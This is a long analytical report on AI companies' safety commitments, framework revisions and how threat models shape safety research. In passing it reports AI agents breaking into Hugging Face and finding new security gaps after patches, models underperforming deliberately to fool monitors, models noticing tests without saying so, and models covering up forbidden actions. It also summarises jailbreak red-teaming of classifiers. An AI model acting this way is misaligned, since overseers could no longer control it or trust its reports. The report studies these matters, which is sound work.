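Repairs made after an incident also tend to be narrow. In early July, OpenAI closed the gaps that agents had used, but within days they had found others, and in September the weakness was in a different place again. Analysis and deliberate testing can find gaps that no model has used yet, as OpenAI's tests did in October. The most plausible account is that the break-in determined how urgently OpenAI acted and how much it was willing to spend, but that its choice of protections depended on earlier analysis.

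Waiting for incidents is a poor strategy even if they are more persuasive. Cotra worries that the next group of agents could hide its activity better, or that a company could cover it up, so there may not be another warning this clear. The problem is worse for biological weapons, because the first unmistakable incident could be the catastrophe that the threat model describes.

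## Do companies keep their commitments or change them?

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI promised stronger safeguards and a rewritten framework. AI companies have so far done much of what they promised, but they have also missed some deadlines and argued over what other promises meant. The largest departures came when a company rewrote a commitment before the commitment could constrain it.

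### Scores for the White House commitments

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what 16 signatories had done to meet them by the end of 2024. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives a company one point for each yes supported by its own publications.

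The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, although Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first group. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Actual compliance may well be better than these scores. A missing document counts as a zero, yet only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some signatories build few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

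The scores also do not show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all large developers that might have done the same work without a promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check because they came with a deadline. METR found that only twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. SaferAI's low scores measure how demanding the frameworks are, so a company could keep its Seoul promise to publish one and still score badly.

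### Four disputes over compliance

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and called the release experimental. It published no safety report on the model for about three weeks, and the first version contained little detail. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had earlier explained that it would publish the report when the model became generally available, and it replied that it was honouring the commitments. The two sides disagree over whether the commitments cover an experimental release. Google's reading is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a safety report, since the public was already using the model.

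xAI's case is the clearest. In February 2025, it published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May without any acknowledgement from the company, and the new framework appeared in August.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards against misalignment that the company's own framework required at that level. If so, OpenAI may have broken a California law, in effect since January, that penalises large developers for violating their own frameworks. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that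 it had complied with the law.

The allegation about Claude Mythos Preview depends on two duties in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The company had to publish a discussion of a model's risks when it "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model. It also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and Anthropic published its discussion 42 days later, on 7 April.

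Critics argue that the first duty applied earlier, because some partner companies had access to the model weeks before the announcement. It is harder for Anthropic to reply that a few selected partners are not the public, because it seems to have treated the April release, which was also limited to selected organisations, as triggering the duty. The case on the second duty is weaker, because the 30 days run from Anthropic's own determination and the policy set no deadline for making one. Anthropic did not breach this duty if it made the determination on or after 8 March, or if it never considered the extra risk "significant". The company is not known to have answered the allegation. Its July 2026 policy rewords both duties but still counts the 30 days from Anthropic's own determination.

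Except in xAI's case, the two sides largely agree on what happened but disagree about what a word or phrase in the promise means. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the disputed wording themselves, while Google was interpreting a text that many companies had signed.

Anthropic also disclosed some of its own lapses in October 2024. It had finished a round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and run one set of tests that was not designed to establish the safety margin its policy called for. The company judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. They were minor, but outsiders would have struggled to discover most of them, so the public record of broken commitments is probably incomplete.

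### Measuring how promises change

A company can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies to measure how often companies make such changes and how clearly they tell readers. Changes counted as material if they altered, for example, what a commitment covers, how strongly it binds the company or what follows from a test result.

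Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI research. An older version referred to a model "substantially accelerating" progress and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no number. Google announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels but did not mention removing the number.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision would learn of it. The account might identify the change and its direction, mention only the general area, or leave it out. This gives two rates:

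strict rate = (changes left out + changes only partly identified) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = changes left out ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes ten material changes, and its announcement explains four, alludes to three and omits three. The strict rate of unexplained changes is 60%, because it includes the three that the announcement only alludes to. The lenient rate is 30%.

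Companies published an account of eight of the twelve revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. Neither rate includes xAI's four revisions, because xAI published no account of them.

Zhu also found that, across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document or a list of recommendations. If the 173 new commitments also count as changes, that share falls to slightly under half. Neither percentage measures whether a framework became weaker overall, because both count every change equally, and a new duty to publish a report does not make up for a lost promise to stop.

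Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict measure, they failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones in their accounts, and the share was higher for weakened commitments in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes. The people who write a changelog may give more attention to what they have added because they are prouder of it.

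These figures need some caution because AI models did much of the coding. Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass through all 710 commitments and ran every reliability check, while Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. No other person coded the commitments independently, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the sample. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an announcement was clear or partial. Even so, their strict rates were only three to six percentage points lower than Zhu's on the same sample, and they also found that most changes weakened the commitments. The lenient rate is safer to use because it doesn't depend on the distinction between clear and partial announcements.

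A redline, a copy of the new text with every edit marked, would solve most of this problem. Anthropic publishes one for most revisions but did not for its largest, in February 2026. Zhu found 86 material changes in that revision, and Anthropic's account clearly identified 28 of them. One change it didn't mention was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might call for stronger safeguards.

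### A narrower promise about insiders

A change to a commitment can be troubling even when it is visible. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4, including a security standard meant to prevent the theft of model weights. On 14 May, days before the standard took effect, Anthropic amended a footnote that defined which thieves the standard had to stop. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

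Anthropic narrowed the stronger standard in its if-then commitment, called the change a minor revision, and published a redline. The timing matters because the company was about to find that it could not rule out a dangerous ability, a finding that required the stronger standard to be in place. Anthropic then declared that it had met the narrowed standard.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, has since partly explained the change. He says some staff had understood the standard to cover even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, while others had always assumed something easier. He considered the harder target unrealistic in the time available. By his account, the amendment resolved a real confusion, but in favour of the version that let Opus 4 launch on schedule. His account also suggests that under a strict reading of the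 old footnote, Anthropic would have had to delay the model or fall short of its policy.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The February 2026 revision, Version 3, went much further. It removed the October 2024 policy's public promise that Anthropic would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Most readers had taken this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

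Anthropic's new policy turned several of its earlier promises into recommendations for the whole industry. One was to have security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the model weights. Another was to write an affirmative case for a model able to replace an entry-level researcher. The new policy recommends a similar argument, but only at a higher threshold.

The old promise had always had an escape clause, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace through the earlier versions in their GovAI analysis. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. In 2024, it broadened the clause to cover any competitor that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to make a serious case to the US government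 for regulation.

Version 3 therefore mainly changed the policy's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker requirements and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic is unsure what its competitors are doing, because it would once have kept the stricter requirements by default and now keeps the weaker ones.

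In return, Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but the company has met at least some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. Anthropic both set that goal and judged whether it was met.

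GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. Zhu found that 56 of the 60 changes to existing commitments in version 3 weakened, removed or relocated them. Both can be right, because GovAI is describing the safeguards on current models, while many of the commitments Zhu counted concern what Anthropic would do later with more dangerous models.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

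Karnofsky led the work on version 3 and had helped METR develop the original idea of such policies in 2023. He argues that they were supposed to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to create agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never their main purpose.

His argument from competition is that a careful company achieves little by slowing down alone, because some of its rivals are close behind and would take advantage of the pause. The careful company would lose its influence and its ability to study the most capable models, and the dangerous models would arrive anyway. Anthropic gave the same reason in the policy itself, though it added that the situation, which it expected to face, "has not yet arisen".

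Karnofsky thought that keeping the old promise could have forced Anthropic to pause development, possibly for years, or to restrict its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The next level of safeguards, in his view, might require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years, and he saw no other way to build such protection in that time. Anthropic cites a report from RAND, a research organisation, which found that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

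A promise this demanding also gives a company a reason to avoid concluding that a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is still strong evidence, because he was closely involved in the process and what he reports is awkward for his employer. It also fits Anthropic's record, since the company was more cautious about biological weapons, where its safeguards were ready, than about AI research.

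His other main reason is that a company may be unable to show that a risk is low and also unable to show that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models posed little biological risk. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and notes that more powerful models are available by the time laboratory studies finish.

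Early advocates of these policies hoped that crossing a threshold would alarm governments and other companies into acting. Karnofsky now expects that a company pausing inside the zone of ambiguity would seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that a unilateral pause might someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but does not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

### The critics' case and GovAI's verdict

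Many critics' main objection is that people had relied on the promise. Some say that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that others chose their careers partly because they believed this. Karnofsky accepts that readers could easily get the impression that the policy was binding and that Anthropic was responsible for it, but he says he has seen few concrete examples of people making plans because of it. GovAI also concludes that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

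A related objection is that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can delete the commitment when the time comes. This applies to all voluntary frameworks, but especially to version 3, because Anthropic removed the promise just as keeping it began to require real sacrifices. Karnofsky answers that waiting until the last moment to remove it would have set a worse example, and that the old requirements were already distorting the company's work every day.

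His argument about incentives also supports a different remedy. A company tempted to misjudge its own models to avoid an expensive consequence could drop the consequence or let someone else make the judgement. Anthropic mostly dropped the consequence. It has since taken a step towards outside judgement by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, but its executives still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

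Dropping the pause because of the zone of ambiguity is not neutral either. The old policy placed the burden of proof on the company. Without the promise to pause, development can continue while the evidence is unclear, which Karnofsky himself says may be a long time. The choice between keeping and dropping the pause depends mainly on whether a needless delay seems worse than a release that turns out to be dangerous.

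Critics also reject the idea that companies must simply adapt to competition. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI safety campaigner, argues that companies created the race they now cite by stalling regulation for years, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Anthropic has supported some regulation, so the charge applies less to it than to the industry as a whole. But GovAI argues, more mildly, that if only strong rules can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for them than it was in early 2026.

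Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to version 3 but became more positive as they studied it. They believe that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies the release would attract much less attention. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

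However, researchers at GovAI doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They think it had three realistic options: keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise and later invoke the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because relying on the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk. They conclude that the effect of version 3 will depend on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies respond.

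This verdict depends on the assumption that Anthropic would not have kept its word. If that is right, version 3 made the policy more honest without making the public much less safe. But if there was even a modest chance that Anthropic would have paused, the public lost a safeguard that Risk Reports cannot replace.

### A delay that no promise required

Some evidence on this point came nine months later, on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model. Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had pushed back the model's training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a delay to the public release and limits on use by employees.

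Johnson quotes Amodei describing two separate decisions. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also delayed the full internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Both decisions count as delays on the four-step scale, and Anthropic has given a safety finding as the reason for at least the first. It may extend the six weeks if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

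The policy did not require any of this. In the July version, Anthropic wrote only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that its remaining promises do not cover. The delay therefore weakens Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own, though six weeks is far less than the years he had in mind. The wording of a framework also seems to be a poor guide to whether a company will pause, since both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed their most advanced work in the autumn of 2026, even though Anthropic had deleted its promise and OpenAI had kept an instruction to halt.

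Anthropic also faced other pressures. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Rumours also circulated that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Five days after the delay, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had each found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. Amodei had said that no security incident prompted the delay, and nothing public contradicts this, but outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration mattered.

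Investors reacted better to the delay than the competition argument might suggest, with Anthropic's shares rising about 7% when the market opened. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of how many customers or how much of its technical lead Anthropic will lose over six weeks. According to Johnson, Amodei made clear that Anthropic would not stand aside while competitors passed it, and that the pause was partly meant to encourage other companies to call for a larger one.

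This is part of what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger thezvi who criticised the handling of Mythos, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this trade-off is a bad one if the "top" is itself "woefully inadequate". Amodei still rejects a complete pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but now argues that the industry needs to slow down.

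### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

If keeping a promise would put one company at too great a disadvantage to its competitors, the obvious answer is for all of them to make the same promise. OpenAI moved towards this position during the autumn. *The AI policy window is open*, published on 9 September by the company's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. In November, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki had proposed common limits and a common way to measure progress towards them.

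OpenAI developed the idea on 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, developers would have to show at each agreed threshold that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The limits could rise as confidence in safety improved. If every company followed the same rules, none would fall behind the others by waiting.

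OpenAI wants to judge when a model reaches a threshold partly by its perplexity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains that this measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the n pieces of text that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2.

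Perplexity has advantages as a measure for an agreement between rivals, because it is cheap to run, produces a single number and does not require companies to agree on what "meaningful" help for a novice would be. But it has little connection to any threat model. Companies now improve their models partly through reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, which can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Results also depend on which text testers choose and whether the model saw it during training. Perplexity could show that models in general are advancing quickly, but not whether a particular model can help someone make a weapon. OpenAI proposes using it alongside other tests, which would have to provide much of the evidence about specific threats.

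The first safety check would measure how well people can monitor a model. This would be a demanding test for OpenAI itself, because its monitors were much worse at detecting deliberate underperformance in Astra than in its predecessor. OpenAI released Astra despite that decline, so a shared rule could have forced it to decide differently.

Whether companies would accept such a rule depends on why they are racing. If they would all prefer to slow down together, and continue only because they fear their rivals will, shared thresholds could work, provided that each company can check on the others. Karnofsky doubts that the industry is like this. He thinks some companies would welcome a rival's pause and keep going themselves. If he is right, a voluntary agreement would fail and only a law could bind them. Lehane's call for mandatory rules suggests that OpenAI does not expect voluntary standards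 to be enough either.

Checking compliance would be difficult even between willing companies. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought a slowdown would be credible only if several leading developers in more than one country stopped under the same conditions and could verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". OpenAI's proposal does not yet specify where the first threshold would be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

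## Do threat models steer safety research?

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model to improve its misuse classifiers and internal monitoring. How good such safeguards are when a company needs them depends largely on research it began months or years earlier. The company could use a threat model to identify which protections it will need and choose its research accordingly. It might instead choose the work most likely to succeed, or the work that helps sell its products.

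### How Anthropic came to build its classifiers

Anthropic's work on jailbreaks is the clearest case of research that followed from a written threat model. Holden Karnofsky believes the company's models resist jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something very much like its policy. He says researchers prioritized classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to stop jailbreaks. Anthropic also says it developed its classifiers to comply with the policy.

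To build the classifiers, staff write a list of rules describing which requests and answers are dangerous and which are harmless. A language model uses the rules to generate many example conversations, and the classifiers learn from these to recognise dangerous content. The classifier that reads the model's answers can stop an answer partway through.

Anthropic published the first test results for its classifiers in early 2025. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then tried 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks on an improved version, and 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% against a model without classifiers. The improved version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary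 users' requests and needed 23.7% more computing power. In a public trial that February, four participants got past all eight levels, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak.

In a newer test, Anthropic (2026) compared an automated system for finding jailbreaks with human testers. It ran the system against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, using eight questions from its reward programme for outside testers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human testers had taken weeks or months. The system helps Anthropic find weaknesses, but the result also suggests that a well-equipped attacker could find them quickly. Eight weeks after finishing the system, Anthropic paused general releases because its classifiers were not good enough. It has not said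 whether the system's findings contributed to that decision.

To move Anthropic's classifiers from the laboratory into its services, engineers had to integrate them and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose legitimate questions the classifiers had blocked, decided who should get exemptions, and made sure partner companies offering Claude ran the same checks. Karnofsky recalls that many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a shared goal that the company's leaders had publicly endorsed, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved. Anthropic had also published a report explaining its safeguards, so when someone later proposed changing them, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to justify the change in the next update.

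Karnofsky has a stake in the matter because he helped design such policies. But his account is more credible because he says he is unsure whether strong protection on so few topics was worth the effort.

Dario Amodei explains the safeguards differently. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 reply to a critic in which Amodei says that Anthropic has strong biological safeguards because it saw concerning results in uplift trials and blocked possible attempts at misuse. This may explain why Anthropic kept strengthening the safeguards, but it explains their origin less well, because Anthropic had planned real-time classifiers by October 2024 and tested them months before the Opus 4 trial. Amodei also counts the safeguards among the measures that were "very costly to us commercially", so immediate commercial need is unlikely to explain them. The threat model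 and the policy built on it explain this choice best, although it helped that the classifiers turned out to work.

### Security, and goals that seemed out of reach

Karnofsky is less satisfied with what the policy did for security. It led Anthropic to expand its security work, but also to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. A threat model focused on weight theft did steer the work here, but perhaps too narrowly, since an intruder who can't copy a huge weight file might still be able to tamper with a model's training.

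Preparation for the next level of safeguards went worse. Staff generally took that level to mean protection against state-backed attackers. In Karnofsky's account, the new goals seemed daunting and the earlier urgency disappeared. Staff could pursue long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

Karnofsky concluded that public goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner will probably get faster by trying to beat their own record than by trying to beat the world record. This is a sensible way to manage staff, but it means that companies choose goals partly by how achievable they are. State-backed theft of model weights is hard to prevent, but that doesn't make it less harmful, so a company that sets only achievable goals could meet all of them and remain exposed to the worst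 attacks.

### What happened to the roadmap goals

Anthropic applied this lesson in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of non-binding goals it introduced when it dropped its promise to pause. The roadmap's record of changes shows what happened when goals needed the same staff.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old roadmap entries, lists an early goal of simulating how the company would operate under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside world. The first phase was due on 15 May 2026, but ten days earlier Anthropic postponed it to 30 September and moved the resources to a broad programme of basic security improvements. It expected the basic work to do more for safety, and early discussions had made staff doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. This partly corrected the imbalance that Karnofsky had described.

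In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the postponed goal. Staff had built prototypes to measure how much extreme security would slow their work, and had begun using some of the necessary controls. They had not focused on physical security, which the original project was meant to cover. A companion project produced a working prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. This could reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered or replaced a model.

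Anthropic's roadmap sets a target date of 1 July 2027 for the basic security programme. In the same roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the security programme could be finished too late.

For its alignment goal, Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, the document describing how the company wants Claude to behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. That result is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic had designed the check to find inconsistencies that Claude could detect. The company also tested its arguments about alignment on deliberately misaligned models, though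 less extensively than it had intended.

In October it retired the whole goal while reconsidering which alignment goals would be most effective. The roadmap now has no dated goal under its alignment heading, although a separate goal for monitoring internal AI development covers bad behaviour by both AI and employees.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Laying out a threat model this way can guide research, because it shows which claims the conclusion depends on and where the evidence is thin. The report's limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

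### Why the interpretability team changed course

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, could help with that problem. In April 2025, Amodei wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that they might understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful. Anthropic's interpretability team was then mainly trying to break a network down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce its behaviour.

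Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the interpretability team had changed its priorities over the previous year. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, alongside new basic research on how models think. It wants to catch misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in writing, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

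Some of Lindsey's reasons concern the danger itself. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported a similar change in Astra. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may therefore miss more. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

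Tractability also mattered. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) had described one way to do this translation in May.

A model represents each step of its work as a long list of numbers called an activation. The method trains one copy of the model to describe an activation in ordinary language and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training adjusts both copies so that the rebuilt numbers match the originals as closely as possible. A vague description would leave out information that the second copy needs, so the descriptions tend to become more informative.

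The researchers used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This finding bears directly on the limitation in the August Risk Report. Because the method's training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable, the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind for some of the monitors on its running systems, but Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

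Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress with experiments. Two companies with different frameworks moved in the same direction, which suggests that experience with the research mattered more than the wording of either framework.

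Commercial need may also have contributed, because better monitors help a company deploy new models. Anthropic's November delay can't have caused a change that had been under way for a year, but the general incentive is older than the delay. Most likely, the threat of hidden misalignment motivated the team throughout, and tractability determined its methods. Recent incidents and weaker written reasoning made quick results more valuable.

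This choice carries a risk. If models become good enough to mislead monitors based on today's methods, researchers may need the deeper understanding the old agenda was meant to provide, and they will have spent less time on it.

### Which threats appear in published papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches to safety. It adds two newer approaches on which the companies had published nothing.

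They also considered which approaches the companies had reason to pursue, and singled out three that they thought companies might continue to neglect:

- Model organisms of misalignment: models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly so that they can study the problem.
- Multi-agent safety: the risks that arise when AI systems interact.
- Safety by design: new ways of building AI that would make its safety easier to guarantee.

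The prediction has had mixed results. Anthropic took up research on model organisms, and now uses these deliberately misaligned models to test the arguments in its Risk Reports. The need to support a claim about a threat probably created demand for this research, which had little obvious commercial value. The warning about multi-agent safety looks stronger after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of cooperating agents.

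*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and newer study, covering research up to March 2025. It collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. It found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with a set of high-stakes problems in actual use, such as misinformation, persuasion, and errors in medical or financial settings.

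Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers in total and the universities 3,578.

| Topic | Companies' papers | Share of their total | Universities' papers | Share of their total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
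| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, and about a third as large a share to misinformation. This fits a commercial explanation, since customers notice wrong answers and may stop paying. But companies and universities devoted about the same small share to persuasion and related problems, so profit can't fully explain why those problems get so little research.

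Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of some research topics on both commercial incentives and a concern with existential risk that treats the model itself as the main source of danger. Their point about existential risk is evidence that threat models do steer research. Alignment and dangerous-capability testing are roughly what the frontier safety frameworks call for, while most of the neglected topics, such as copyright and medical errors, fall outside them. Companies may have followed their written threat models fairly well and still neglected harms that their frameworks don't cover.

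These figures measure effort only roughly. The researchers found the high-stakes papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which would miss a paper on persuasion that used other words. They also left out system cards, where companies publish many of their test results. Their sample ends before the first designations of May 2025, so it can't show how companies responded to them.

Companies may also keep useful research secret to avoid helping attackers or to stay ahead of competitors. Much safety work also produces no paper. For example, a count of publications would barely reflect the work of the staff who fitted classifiers into Anthropic's products, answered complaints and granted exemptions.

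*Research*, Anthropic's index of its published work, has similar limits. In December 2026, it listed 50 posts by the alignment team, 39 by the team that tests for dangerous abilities, 35 on interpretability and 28 on economics. A post can report a year's work or a week's, so these counts are a poor measure of how many people or how much computing power each team had.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

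In July 2023, OpenAI warned that AI much more intelligent than people could lead to human extinction. It set up a Superalignment team to learn how to control such systems within four years, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the work over that period.

The pledge was less generous than it sounded because it was worded as a share of the company's original computing power. If that computing power grew fivefold, the pledged 20% would be only 4% of the new total.

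The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing allocation had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more.

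Commercial need explains this outcome better than the threat model does, since OpenAI had stated the threat in very strong terms. The difficulty of the problem may also have contributed, because nobody knew how to align a superintelligence or what the work would require. But the team said it could use the computing power it was asking for.

Anthropic's policy made strong safeguards a condition of releasing a sufficiently capable model, so the people who wanted to launch it also needed the classifiers to work. OpenAI, by contrast, could release all its products of 2023 and 2024 without solving superalignment, so the team working on it had to compete for chips with projects that would earn money sooner. OpenAI accepted a large computing bill for monitoring only after its agents had broken into another company.

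### Spending on the danger itself

Comparing safety teams leaves out the money companies spend on making their models more capable. Amodei's October reply was to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed actions by Anthropic that seemed at odds with its warnings. Mowshowitz's summary of the list includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team designing the company's own chips, and heavy internal spending on using AI to speed up AI research.

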